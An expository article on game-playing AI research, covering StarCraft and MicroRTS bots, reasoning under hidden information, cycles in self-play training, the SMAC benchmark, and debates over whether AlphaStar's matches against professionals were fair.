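Bot programmers commonly divide the game by time scale. In Ontañón and colleagues' scheme, strategy covers what to build and which kind of army to aim for, and a player changes it about every three minutes. Tactics, such as where to place groups of units, change about every 30 seconds, and the control of single units changes every second or so. In a 25-minute match, a strategy module therefore makes about eight decisions, while a program choosing frame by frame makes 36,000. But the modules share the same minerals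 and units, so the program needs a way to settle conflicts between them.

A program can also learn to choose among larger actions. *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (Pang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) extracted common sequences of commands from expert games for its program to choose from, which cut the number of actions about tenfold. With a second layer of control and opponents of gradually increasing strength, the program learned within days to win more than 93% of its games against the strongest built-in AI that does not cheat. A year earlier, DeepMind's networks, which chose basic commands, had failed to beat the easiest built-in AI. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Pang and colleagues' program started with sequences that experts had worked out.

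The approach worked against other researchers' bots too. In *Macro action selection with deep reinforcement learning in StarCraft*, a 2018 paper on the first StarCraft, a bot called LastOrder won 83% of 8,484 games against the entrants in the previous year's AIIDE contest. But two of those entrants, Iron and PurpleWave, each won more than 97% of their games against it.

Other researchers kept tree search but had it choose among scripts. A script is a fixed rule for controlling a unit, such as "attack the nearest enemy" or "retreat when damaged". If a player has 50 units with ten possible actions each, there are 10^50 combinations. Limiting each unit to one of four scripts still leaves about 10^30. Portfolio Greedy Search, which David Churchill and Buro published in 2013, improves the choice for one unit at a time while keeping the others fixed, so one pass over the army takes only 200 trials.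 A later method assigns one script to each type of unit, which leaves 64 combinations for an army of three types. Puppet Search, from Buro's group in 2015, uses scripts that can play the whole game and searches only over the few choices that those scripts leave open.

With abstraction, a program can no longer find plans that its scripts cannot express. If none of the four scripts makes a damaged unit hide behind a healthy one, the program cannot discover that manoeuvre by searching. Moraes and Lelis (2017), in *Asymmetric Action Abstractions for Multi-Unit Control in Adversarial Real-Time Games*, note that the best strategy in the full game is always at least as good as the best one in a simplified version. But in practice, a program can find good strategies for the full game only when the battle is small. Moraes and Lelis proposed a compromise in which a few selected units keep all their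 actions while scripts limit the rest. In simulated battles, their search algorithms clearly beat the best earlier ones.

### MicroRTS: a test with the fog removed

The small game μRTS, also written MicroRTS, lets researchers study planning without most of StarCraft's other difficulties. Workers gather resources and build bases and barracks, and barracks produce three kinds of soldier. Light units are fast and catch ranged ones, ranged units shoot heavy ones from a distance, and heavy units defeat light ones. *CausalXRL* (2026) describes a version in which the map is a 16-by-16 grid and a program receives 27 numbers about each square.

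The annual MicroRTS AI competition began in 2017. Ontañón, Barriga and colleagues (2018) wrote in *The First MicroRTS Artificial Intelligence Competition* that they wanted entrants to work on the research problems of RTS games rather than the engineering that a commercial game demands. In the main track, both sides see the whole map, nothing is left to chance, and every bot has a simulator for looking ahead. A bot therefore has a fully visible position and an exact simulator, as AlphaGo did, but it still faces simultaneous moves, many units to command at once, and a limit of 100 milliseconds per step.

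Even so, tree search did not become the dominant approach. Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues (2026) report in *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* that the winners in 2020 and 2021, CoacAI and Mayari, followed hand-written rules. So did the 2024 winner, TMA, which picks one of four scripts at every step based on two yes-or-no questions about the state of the game. Search has been more useful as a supplement to scripts. The hardest opponent for Huang and colleagues' trained network was Droplet, a bot that uses scripts to guide its tree search. Droplet usually destroyed the network's first barracks, which few other bots did, and the network kept trying to rebuild it until it ran out of resources.

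Looking ahead can still win contests in simpler games. *Planet Wars AI @ IEEE WCCI 2026* (Lucas, 2026) reported that the latest winner in Planet Wars, a game about sending ships between planets, combined hand-written rules with simulations of the outcomes of its proposed actions. Organisers have also started a MicroRTS LLM Competition, which tests language models against six reference bots.

In 2023, Goodfriend's RAISocketAI became the first program trained by reinforcement learning to win the MicroRTS competition. It won 72% of its games on the eight maps entrants knew in advance, the best result among 11 submissions. Mayari, a reference bot that was ineligible to win, scored 82% overall but lost most of its games against RAISocketAI. Training took the equivalent of 70 days on one graphics processor. Goodfriend first rewarded the program mainly for useful steps such as gathering resources,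 then gradually shifted the reward to winning. RAISocketAI contained seven networks and chose between them based on the map and the computer's speed.

RAISocketAI probably lost many games because it forfeited its turn whenever it needed more than 100 milliseconds. On one small map, it won nearly every game in three batches and lost nearly every game in the other two, although the rules and opponents were the same. Goodfriend suspected that slow servers had pushed it over the time limit.

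RAISocketAI did worst on the largest map, where it won 34% of its contest games. In Goodfriend's tests on that map, it never beat CoacAI or Mayari. Attacking at once works on the smaller maps, but building up an army first seems to work better on the largest. Games there averaged about 3,500 steps for a later version of the program, compared with 925 on the next largest map. RAISocketAI discounted wins and losses by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a result 925 steps away keeps 40% of its weight and a result 3,500 steps away keeps 3%.

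Goodfriend tried to get around this by first training a network to imitate older bots. On the largest map, the imitator beat Mayari in 40% of games and CoacAI in 20%. Further reinforcement learning made it better against a simple rushing script, but its win rate fell to 5% against Mayari and zero against CoacAI. The long delay before the game's result is a likely cause, but the larger map's many additional positions and commands to explore may also have contributed.

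In October 2026 Leenders and colleagues tried to combine abstraction with learned control. In their system, a strategist chooses a command for each of four areas: the economy, army composition, army posture, and worker use. This gives 192 possible combinations, and the strategist usually chooses again only every 150 steps. A neural network called the executor then controls the units. Its training rewarded it for winning and pushed it to carry out each command successfully at least 80% of the time.

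The researchers compared the system with an ordinary network that had the same amount of training against the same opponents. On one map, the ordinary network won 1% of its games against RAISocketAI, while the system won 34%. Against ObiBotKenobi, another bot that neither had trained against, the win rates were 55% and 97%. Both systems won nearly every game against most of the weaker opponents.

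The executor did about as well with one fixed set of commands for each opponent as it did with the strategist, so the improvement did not come from changing strategy during the game. The researchers attribute it to training the executor with commands. That explanation is plausible but not settled, because each system was trained only once and the executor also had an extra component for choosing which soldiers to produce.

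The executor did not follow every command. When ordered to attack, it did not move the army, even though it had met its target for that order in training. It did follow orders about which units to build, and those orders could decide a game. From the same position against CoacAI, the executor won all eight games when ordered to build light units and lost all eight when ordered to build heavy ones.

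## What does hidden information demand, and why must a player model the opponent?

Both sides in the main MicroRTS contest see the whole map, so bots always know the current state of the game. StarCraft players have to work out what the opponent probably has and decide how much effort to put into scouting. They also have to guess what the opponent will do next, because an opening that beats one plan loses to another.

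### From one position to many

A Go player can see the whole position, but what a StarCraft player sees is consistent with many positions. Suppose a scout sees one barracks in the enemy base and then dies. A minute later the enemy may have added a second barracks, a second base or some defences, and the player's screen looks the same in all three cases. The player therefore needs a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible position. When new evidence arrives, the player drops the positions it rules out and raises the probability of those that made the evidence likely.

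In a small enough game, a program can store a list of every position consistent with what it has seen. Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, present Obscuro, a program that does this for Fog of War chess, where players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. The list usually holds no more than a million positions, but it can grow from hundreds to millions and shrink again within a few moves. Obscuro cannot analyse them all in one turn, so it draws a few hundred at random and computes a strategy for those. It won 16 of 20 games against the top player on Chess.com's leaderboard.

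No program could keep such a list for StarCraft, because ten unseen units on a map of 128 by 128 squares can stand in about 10^42 arrangements. A program has to approximate, and Ben Weber and colleagues did this with "particles". Each particle is one guess about where an enemy unit has gone, and the program moves it in a straight line from where the unit disappeared. A bot with such a memory would be less likely to walk back into tank fire as soon as the tanks were out of sight.

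Ontañón and colleagues found little other published work on the problem in 2013, because most researchers let their programs see everything. Most game companies did too. In a 2011 talk about the Warcraft and StarCraft series, Bob Fitch said the computer opponent sometimes sent out scouts it did not need, so that players would not notice it was cheating.

Neural networks can develop something like a belief without being explicitly taught to. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to play Generals.io, a simple RTS game on a grid in which each side tries to capture the other's hidden base. Players see only the squares they own and the adjoining ones, but a public scoreboard shows each side's total land and army. If the opponent's land stops growing while their army keeps increasing, they may be preparing an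 attack. The network's input includes the last 512 steps of these totals.

The researchers examined the network's 56 attention heads, components that give some parts of the input more weight than others. One head tended to focus on the likely location of the enemy base. After the two sides had met but before the base was visible, the head's strongest focus was on the correct patch of the map in 32% of turns, and within one patch of it in 79%. Random guessing would give 1.6% and 12%. The head clearly carries information about the base's location, but the researchers did not establish that the network uses that information to choose moves.

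Ontañón and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty, and scouting and memory help with only one of them. A player can use them to work out what the opponent has already built, but needs a model of what the opponent is likely to do to predict decisions it has yet to make.

### What a scout is worth

A small example shows how valuable information can be. Suppose each player chooses one of three openings: an early attack, a fast economy or a defence. The attack usually catches the fast economy unprepared, the fast economy outgrows the defence, and the defence holds off the attack. The table gives a player's chance of winning with each opening, using numbers invented for illustration.

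| Player's opening | Against early attack | Against fast economy | Against defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early attack | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Fast economy | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Defence | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Strategies that beat one another in a circle are called non-transitive. The top three bots at the 2011 AIIDE contest formed such a circle. According to Ontañón and colleagues, Skynet beat UAlbertaBot in 26 of 30 games, UAlbertaBot beat AIUR in 29 of 30, and AIUR beat Skynet in 19 of 30.

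Suppose the opponent attacks with probability *a*, plays the fast economy with probability *e* and defends with probability *d*. The player's chances of winning are then:

- with an early attack, 0.5 + 0.2(*e* − *d*)
- with a fast economy, 0.5 + 0.2(*d* − *a*)
- with a defence, 0.5 + 0.2(*a* − *e*)

The three differences in brackets always add up to zero, so if any is not zero, at least one is positive, and the player can win more than half the time by choosing the matching opening. The opponent can prevent this only by using each opening a third of the time, which makes all three differences zero. If both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy. Game theorists call such a pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium.

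Now suppose the player sends a scout and learns the opponent's opening in time to answer it. The player can always choose the opening that beats it, so the chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.7. But a worker sent across the map gathers nothing and may die, and the player must spend time steering it. In this example, scouting is worthwhile if those drawbacks reduce the chance of winning by less than 0.2.

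Real scouts often learn less. Suppose the scout can discover only whether the opponent has a second base by a certain time, and that there is none in 90% of early attacks, 70% of defences and 20% of fast economies. If all three openings were equally likely beforehand, finding no second base raises the probability of an attack to 50%, with 39% for a defence and 11% for a fast economy. Defending is then the best response and wins about 58% of the time. If the scout does see a second base, a fast economy is the most likely opening, and attacking also wins about 58% of the time. This incomplete information therefore raises the chance of winning by about 0.08, so scouting would no longer be worthwhile if sending the scout lowered that chance by 0.1.

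Knowing an opponent's habits also makes scouting less valuable. Against someone who attacks in 80% of games and splits the rest evenly among other strategies, a player who always defends wins 64% of the time without scouting. Perfect scouting would raise that to only 70%.

### Recognising plans from recorded games

A program can estimate such probabilities from recorded games, where the researcher can see everything the fog hid from the players. In this approach, called plan recognition, the program can count how often players with each opening had a second base after three minutes, then use those counts to interpret what a scout sees.

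Ontañón and colleagues describe several ways to model an opponent in StarCraft. Ben Weber and Michael Mateas labelled recorded games by strategy and trained programs to predict the label. Ethan Dereszynski and colleagues used a hidden Markov model, which treats the player's plan as a hidden state that changes over time and makes certain buildings more likely. The model learns from many recordings how often one stage of a plan follows another. Gabriel Synnaeve and Pierre Bessière grouped similar openings automatically and calculated the probability of each group from the buildings seen so far.

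These methods have two weaknesses. They rely on recordings of particular players, and a new opponent may play differently. Few of them dealt with fog of war, so most did not have to recognise a plan from the few buildings a scout might see before it died. The 2010 AIIDE contest showed how much easier the task is without fog. In a simplified event with the whole map visible, the winner, MimicBot, copied its opponent's building order and took an economic advantage whenever it could.

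### Safe play and exploitation

Players can use what they know about opponents to choose a strategy that no opponent could exploit, or to find and punish a particular opponent's mistakes. Exploitability measures how well a player has done the first. It is how much an opponent who knew the player's strategy and responded perfectly would gain above a fair result. In the example, always attacking has an exploitability of 0.2, because an opponent who knew this would always defend and win 70% of games. The even mixture has an exploitability of zero.

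But the even mixture also wins exactly half its games against everyone, including an opponent who attacks every time. To do better, the player has to abandon it. Suppose the opponent attacks in half of all games and splits the rest evenly between the other two strategies. Always defending then wins 55%, but if the opponent notices and switches to a fast economy, it wins only 30%. Compared with the even mixture, the player has risked 20 percentage points to gain 5. Defending only slightly more often than the even mixture does would reduce both the risk and the gain.

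The poker program Libratus was built for safe play. In January 2017, it beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em over 20 days and 120,000 hands. Its makers, Sandholm and Brown (2017), said in *Science AMA Series*, a public question-and-answer session, that it kept no statistics on its opponents and never looked at their cards, even when they were revealed. It tried to approximate an equilibrium and still won chips worth $1.8 million, or about $15 a hand. Safe play can win this much because poker, unlike the three openings, offers many ways to make plain mistakes, and an equilibrium strategy profits from them without needing to identify who makes them.

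The same approach has worked in Stratego, a board game in which each player arranges 40 pieces whose types the opponent cannot see. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) tested their program Ataraxos against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. They spread 20 games over three weeks so that Niemeijer could look for weaknesses, and told him that the program would not adapt to him. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew four and lost one.

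These results suggest that a program can beat the best players of a two-player game without modelling them as individuals. Such a program may still have weaknesses that a person would need more than 20 games to find. Researchers later trained opponents that regularly beat superhuman Go programs, even though Go has no hidden information.

### Adapting over a series of games

People could easily exploit the StarCraft bots in the early contests. Buro and Furtak considered the inability to learn quickly one of the biggest weaknesses of computer players in RTS games. They wrote that a human needed only a couple of games to spot an opponent's weaknesses and exploit them.

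A 2012 exhibition match supported this. Skynet, which had won that year's AIIDE contest, faced Mike Lange, a strong Zerg player known as Bakuryu. In the first game, Lange ran a few zerglings around inside Skynet's base, and Skynet sent its soldiers and half its workers to chase them. This gave him time to build a second base and a flying army. He won both games. A person in Skynet's place would probably have seen that the zerglings were a distraction.

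In the 2012 contest, six of the ten bots, including the top four, used stored records of earlier games to choose strategies. AIUR began by choosing at random among six styles of play, then favoured those that had worked against the same opponent. UAlbertaBot used a rule that balanced choosing the strategy with the best results so far against trying others. Win rates fluctuated in the early rounds and settled as the bots learned. AIUR and UAlbertaBot swapped second and third place compared with the year before, but Skynet still won.

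This kind of learning is slow because a bot can learn little about why it won or lost from the result alone. In the three-opening example, the best answer wins seven games out of ten on average and the next best wins five, but luck alone often shifts either number by one or two. A bot would need dozens of games to be confident about which opening worked. A person who watches a recording of one loss can see which opening the opponent used, and may need only one more game to check whether it is a habit.

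### When self-play goes round in circles

Non-transitive strategies also cause trouble in training. Suppose each new version of a program learns the best response to the previous version. The first version plays a fast economy, the second attacks, the third defends, and the fourth plays a fast economy again. If each version beats its predecessor in 70% of games, a lead of about 147 Elo points, the program appears to have gained about 440 points after three rounds, but it is playing exactly as it did at the start.

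A program can avoid this by training against a pool of its earlier versions. If the pool contains all three openings equally often, no opening wins more than half the games, so the program gains nothing by switching. AlphaGo drew its training opponents from such a pool, and AlphaStar's league training added agents trained only to find weaknesses in others.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that games people enjoy have a typical shape. If height stands for overall strength and width for the number of strategies at each level that beat one another in circles, the shape resembles a spinning top. Most of the circles are in the middle because very weak strategies lose to almost everything and very strong ones beat almost everything.

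Some games provably contain enormous circles of strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. If players can exchange signals before the result is settled, each strategy can begin by identifying itself through its moves. Both players can then win or lose on purpose according to a table agreed in advance, which can contain any circle. Ten minutes of StarCraft at 60 actions a second leaves room for 36,000 yes-or-no signals, enough for a circle of at least 2^36,000 strategies. This proof has little bearing on actual play, because nobody trying to win would use such strategies.

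Czarnecki and colleagues studied nine games. For eight small board games, including Connect Four and Go on 3 by 3 and 4 by 4 boards, they created about a thousand players of varying strength and recorded who beat whom. All the games had the spinning-top shape. They then simulated training with player pools of different sizes. Small pools cycled between strategies in every game, while pools above a certain size reached the best strategies in almost every case.

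The ninth game was StarCraft II, where the researchers used results from matches among 900 agents in AlphaStar's league. The results also formed a spinning top, but Czarnecki and colleagues warn that they reflect how AlphaStar was trained more than the game. The earliest agents looked especially weak because later ones had trained to beat them. There is good evidence that StarCraft has circles, since the 2011 bots formed one without such training. It is less certain whether the circles become rarer among the best StarCraft players.

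Non-transitive strategies appear even in the eight board games, which have no hidden information, so they don't require fog of war. But fog of war may make them harder to avoid. In a game like Go, some fixed strategy is at least as good as any mixture of strategies, even if nobody can find it. When players choose without seeing each other's choices, as in the three-opening example, even perfect players may have to randomise.

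A program can also learn to play well without a large pool of opponents. Straka and colleagues trained their Generals.io program only against the current version of itself, without human games or intermediate rewards. In a two-month test, it finished first in all ten weekly rankings and won 189 games to 67 against the player the community considers the best ever.

Sokota and colleagues' work on Stratego suggests that such training can avoid going round in circles if the program doesn't change its strategy too sharply in response to the latest opponent. They made smaller changes as training went on and discouraged the network from committing too strongly to any one choice. In the three-opening example, a program trained this way can drift towards the even mixture instead of jumping from one opening to the next. Straka and colleagues also rewarded varied choices. For actual play, they averaged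 the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand rounds of training, and for most of the training this averaged version was about 65 Elo points stronger than the latest one. However, Generals.io has only one kind of unit, so it probably has fewer distinct strategies to cover than StarCraft.

### Why the poker methods did not carry over

Poker programs had already beaten professionals in a game of hidden information when laboratories began working on StarCraft. At the end of 2017, Sandholm and Brown named StarCraft and Dota 2 as possible next steps for their research. But the strongest programs for both games relied on learning and did not use the kind of search that had made Libratus, Sandholm and Brown's poker program, successful.

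Before a match, Libratus computed a rough strategy for a simplified version of poker. During play, it repeatedly worked out a more detailed strategy for the part of the game it had reached. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, explain why this is harder than analysing a chess position. A chess player can study an endgame without knowing how it arose. In poker, an opponent's large bet suggests a strong hand only if the opponent would not make the same bet with a weak one, so the right response depends on what the opponent would have done in situations that never occurred.

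For the same reason, a poker program cannot just look a few moves ahead and score the resulting positions, as AlphaGo did. In the three-opening example, every opening wins half its games if the opponent mixes evenly. A program that scored the openings on that assumption would rate them all equally and might attack every time. The opponent could then defend every time and win 70%. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) points out that Libratus avoided this problem by always calculating to the end of the hand. This took so much computation that Libratus used a precomputed strategy for the first half of each hand. A StarCraft match can last 36,000 frames, compared with only a few rounds of betting in a poker hand.

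The amount of hidden information matters too. A player in Texas hold'em has one of 1,326 possible pairs of cards. The opponent doesn't know which, so a program has to consider what each player would do with every pair. That gives about 1.6 million combinations, which a computer can hold in memory. In Fog of War chess, the corresponding set can contain 10^18 positions, because each player has to consider what the other might think possible, what the other might think the first player thinks possible, and so on. Zhang and Sandholm show two positions that seem unrelated but are connected by nine such steps. They also note that Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, depended on shortcuts that work only in poker.

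Unlike poker, where chance deals the hidden cards and every bet is public, StarCraft mostly hides the opponent's own decisions. This hidden information grows for as long as nobody scouts. Each player's scouting also changes what the other has to consider, since an opponent who has seen a building will act differently from one who has not.

Researchers have since found ways to search with much more hidden information. Stratego has over 10^33 possible arrangements of pieces. In 2022, DeepMind's program DeepNash reached the level of human experts without any search. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, De Vylder et al., 2022) explains that the number of arrangements made existing search methods impractical. Ataraxos brought search back by training a second network to predict the opponent's hidden pieces, using games against itself in which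 those pieces were known. During a match, it draws likely arrangements from this network, plays each candidate move forward under each of them, and shifts its play towards the moves that turn out best. Obscuro reduces computation by ignoring positions that both players know the other has ruled out.

Either method would still be difficult to apply to StarCraft. Stratego and Fog of War chess are turn-based and have far fewer moves per game. Ataraxos also relied on a simulator that runs millions of steps a second, much faster than StarCraft II's engine.

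### A StarCraft test that barely needed eyes

A game can have fog of war without testing whether a program can cope with it. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a set of 14 StarCraft II battles for research on cooperation. A separate learner controls each unit, sees only what is near that unit, and cannot communicate directly with the others. By the end of 2022, other researchers had cited SMAC more than 600 times.

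*SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with units that could not see the battle. During play, each unit received only its own number and the number of time steps that had passed, so it could only learn a fixed routine, such as moving left for ten steps and then firing at enemy number three. On several maps, these blind units won as often as units with normal sight. On others they did worse but still won many battles. The researchers tried two training methods and found only four maps on which blind units could not learn a good routine. One of these maps requires six Protoss soldiers to block a narrow corridor against 24 zerglings.

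Blind units did so well because each map always began with the same units in the same places, and little happened by chance afterwards. In a second test, the researchers used only the time step to predict a trained program's estimates of how well a battle was going. For most of a battle, their error was 5 to 10% of the average estimate. A program could therefore score well on SMAC without learning to react to what it saw, let alone infer what was hidden.

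Even SMAC units that used their observations had little to infer. Ellis and colleagues call partial observation "meaningful" only if one unit sees something that matters to another's decision and that the other does not see and cannot infer. SMAC units could see further than they could shoot and usually started close together, so most of what a unit needed was already in view.

The researchers' new version, SMACv2, chooses the units and their starting positions at random for each battle. Blind units failed to learn a good policy on any of its maps. Programs with normal sight won roughly half their battles between equal armies, but very few when 20 units faced 23. In another test, only the first unit to spot an enemy could keep seeing it, so the others had to infer where to aim from their teammates' behaviour. The best methods struggled to get even modest results in this test, though they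 came close to solving some of the same battles when every unit could see normally.

The enemy in both versions is StarCraft II's built-in AI, which follows a script. SMACv2 therefore tests whether units can share information, but not whether a program can recognise an opponent's plan or respond when it changes.

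## How much of the skill is speed of hand, and what counts as a fair match?

Speed of hand plays no part in Go. A person placed AlphaGo's stones on the board, and *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) points out that a robot arm would hardly have made it a better player or its matches fairer. StarCraft players must carry out their plans with a mouse and keyboard in real time, so a good plan can fail because the player is too slow or clicks in the wrong place. A program that sends commands directly to the game avoids both problems. When AlphaStar beat two professionals in games that DeepMind made public in January 2019, players and researchers disagreed about whether it had won through better strategy or greater speed.

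### What good control is worth

The same army can win or lose depending on how a player controls it. Suppose, for example, that two players each have four identical soldiers. Each soldier can take 40 points of damage and deals 10 points a second, and all of them are within range of one another. If every soldier shoots at a different enemy, both armies die after four seconds.

Now suppose one player has all four soldiers fire at the same enemy, then at the next. They kill one enemy every second, so the enemy army deals 40 points of damage in the first second, then 30, 20 and 10. If it spreads this damage evenly, each of the player's soldiers takes 25 points and all four survive.

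That player needed only four orders, but other manoeuvres need far more. A program can give each of 20 soldiers a separate order every second, so that damaged ones step back while the others keep firing. This takes 1,200 orders a minute, which is more than any person can give.

Speed alone is not enough to beat a professional. DeepMind said most earlier bots performed thousands or even tens of thousands of actions a minute, but none of them came close to professional level. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, an analysis for the research group AI Impacts, makes the same point about simple StarCraft II bots that control dozens of units separately. But Korzekwa notes that an outnumbered player can often win through better control, so speed can decide a match between players who are otherwise close.

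### What actions per minute leaves out

The usual measure of a player's speed is actions per minute (APM), which counts commands whether or not they achieve anything. Professionals average several hundred, but many of their commands are repeats. Korzekwa, a self-described weak player, tested the measure in two matches against the built-in AI. Adding pointless clicks and key presses raised the average from 50 APM to 130, but the two matches went about equally well. With the right computer settings, holding down one key can register more than 100 commands a second, or 6,000 APM.

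Effective APM is meant to correct for this by leaving out commands that only repeat earlier ones or change nothing. But someone has to decide which commands count, and Korzekwa found it surprisingly hard to tell necessary commands from unnecessary ones in recorded games.

An average over a whole match also hides bursts. A player who averages 180 APM over ten minutes may have taken 133 actions a minute for nine minutes and 600 in the minute when the armies fought.

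Neither measure captures precision. Training five more workers may take five presses of the same key, while picking out one wounded soldier in a moving crowd takes a single exact click. The five key presses count for more, though the click is harder. AlphaStar did not have to aim a mouse, because it identified units directly in its commands.

### The games against TLO and MaNa

In December 2018, DeepMind secretly tested AlphaStar against two Team Liquid professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. AlphaStar beat each of them 5–0. Both sides played Protoss on the same map in every game, because DeepMind had trained AlphaStar only for that pairing. This suited MaNa, one of the ten strongest Protoss players, better than TLO, who normally plays Zerg. They also faced a different version of AlphaStar in each game, so they could not rely on what they had learned about one version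 to beat the next.

AlphaStar received a list of units and their properties rather than a screen image, and it could read the details of every visible unit on the map at once. The fog of war still hid other units, so AlphaStar's view was like that of a player who could zoom the camera out to show the whole map. Vinyals said on Reddit that the team had allowed this wider view mostly for computational reasons, since a game without camera moves took only about 1,000 moves.

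When DeepMind announced the results on 24 January 2019, MaNa played one more game, live, against a new version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera, and this time he won. He scouted carefully, built a strong force of Immortals against AlphaStar's Stalkers, and harassed AlphaStar, which responded badly.

### Did speed win the games?

DeepMind argued that AlphaStar had won through better decisions. It averaged 277 actions per minute, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took 350 milliseconds on average to react. It shifted its attention between parts of the map about 30 times a minute, about as often as the professionals. DeepMind also reported that the version with a camera was almost as strong as the version without one.

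This defence has weaknesses. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind added that rapid-fire keys had inflated TLO's APM figure and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective APM were sometimes higher than either player's. The comparison between the two versions came from DeepMind's internal rankings, where programs played other programs. It also tested only the effect of the camera, so it could not rule out an advantage from fast or precise control.

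Korzekwa examined the bursts in more detail, using five-second windows from AlphaStar's five wins over MaNa and from 15 tournament games between professionals. In AlphaStar and MaNa's second game, MaNa's fastest burst was quicker than AlphaStar's, but it came early, when he was switching between his workers and his main building without giving them new orders. AlphaStar's fastest burst came in the battle that probably won it the game. During that burst, AlphaStar moved units into position, concentrated their fire on the most vulnerable enemies and lifted other enemies off the ground to disable them.

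| Measure, in actions per minute | Professionals | AlphaStar |
|---|---|---|
| Average in the second game | 270 (MaNa) | 180 |
| Fastest five seconds in the second game | 615 (MaNa) | 495 |
| Fastest five seconds in combat | Usually 200–350 | Almost 500 or more in every win over MaNa |

Some professionals seemed to go faster in combat, but their bursts also included repeated clicks and orders to buildings. Korzekwa could not confidently say that any of them exceeded 400 to 450 actions per minute (APM) on combat orders alone. AlphaStar averaged more than 500 APM for over five seconds on six occasions, without wasting any actions.

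Korzekwa concluded that speed substantially influenced the match and was probably why AlphaStar won. The evidence for the first claim is good, although Korzekwa was not an expert player and had to judge which actions belonged to combat. The second claim is less certain because nobody knows how a slower AlphaStar would have done.

Surprise may also have helped AlphaStar win. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1*, the AI researcher Vanessa Volz noted that AlphaStar sometimes used strategies its opponent did not know, such as building unusually many workers. She said this made it unclear whether AlphaStar had outthought the professionals or caught them off guard.

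MaNa's win in the live game leaves unclear how much the whole-map view had helped AlphaStar. The version he beat had trained for seven days, half as long as those that had beaten him. The versions that played TLO had also trained for about a week, and they lost 94% of their training games against the ones that later beat MaNa. Too little training could explain AlphaStar's loss. But the camera may have mattered too, since Korzekwa noticed that AlphaStar now seemed less able to act on both sides of the map at once. Or the earlier versions may have had the same weakness, and MaNa did not find it until the sixth game.

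### Seven kinds of fairness

The dispute was mostly about what AlphaStar could see and how it could act. Canaan and colleagues call these input and output fairness, and list five other ways a match between a person and a program can be unequal. The table applies their list to the December games against MaNa.

| Kind of fairness | What it asks | AlphaStar against MaNa |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Do both sides receive the same information? | AlphaStar had exact data on all visible units; MaNa saw one screen at a time |
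| Output | Can both act in the same ways, with the same speed and precision? | AlphaStar sent commands directly to the game; MaNa used a mouse and keyboard |
| Experience | Have both played the same amount? | A version of AlphaStar could have up to 200 years of play behind it |
| Knowledge | Can both use what others have learned? | AlphaStar began by imitating recorded human games; DeepMind had published none of AlphaStar's games |
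| Computing power | Do both have equal power to calculate? | AlphaStar ran on one desktop graphics processor, which is hard to compare with a brain |
| Psychology | Do fatigue and fear affect both? | They could affect only MaNa |
| Common sense | Do both know about the world outside the game? | Only MaNa did |

Contests between people usually have rules only for input and output. Fans praise a player who knows more openings, calculates further ahead or stays calmer, but they may call the same advantages unfair in a machine. Removing all of these advantages would be absurd, because any program's success comes down to calculation, so no result would ever count. Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair match would need an artificial player essentially equivalent to a human, including a human's history of experiences.

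They do not dismiss such matches, but propose a more practical standard from the organisers of robot football, which is to preserve the essence of the game. Robots that ran much faster than people might win without showing that they were better at football. By this standard, AlphaStar did not need to get tired or nervous, but its ability to steer units faster and more precisely than any person is a serious problem.

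Dota 2 players made similar complaints about OpenAI Five. The program received the health and attack strength of every unit in sight, while a person had to click on each unit to see these values. OpenAI gave the program a reaction time of 200 milliseconds, comparable to a person's. This limit did not make the program hesitate or miss, and the AI researcher Mike Cook observed that it still interrupted spells and coordinated powerful abilities in ways that seemed impossible for people.

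Making a program play from screen images would not make a match fully equal either. The program could still judge more accurately than a person whether an enemy was within range. A person, however, can guess even in an unfamiliar game that a coin is worth collecting and a fire is worth avoiding. Canaan and colleagues also warn against requiring all research to use screen images, because researchers would then have to solve computer vision before they could study strategy.

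### The limits on the ladder

In July 2019 DeepMind and Blizzard announced that AlphaStar would play on StarCraft II's European ladder against players who opted in. It played anonymously, so opponents usually did not know they were facing a program. DeepMind now made AlphaStar view the game through a camera and consulted professionals about limits on its speed, and later called these "professionally approved conditions".

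DeepMind's paper on the ladder games, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, argues that StarCraft's designers expected players to have human reaction times and hands, so removing those limits would change the nature of the game. AlphaStar's actions were delayed by the network and by its own computation. According to an interview with Vinyals in Rock Paper Shotgun, it could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, equivalent to 264 a minute. Further limits over longer periods also kept its average rate reasonable.

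The short window prevented AlphaStar from saving up actions for a battle, as it seemed to do against MaNa. If the limit had applied only to each minute's total, AlphaStar could have used all 264 actions in a ten-second fight, a rate of 1,584 a minute.

Korzekwa looked at recordings from players who thought they had met AlphaStar on the ladder, and found bursts of up to 380 APM, none of them in combat. That is higher than the limit of 264, but the two figures may count different things. AlphaStar could choose a group of units and give it an order in a single action, while a person usually has to select the units first.

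The new limits removed much of AlphaStar's advantage. It had to use actions to look around the map, had to remember what was happening out of view, and could no longer sustain the bursts of rapid actions it had used against MaNa.

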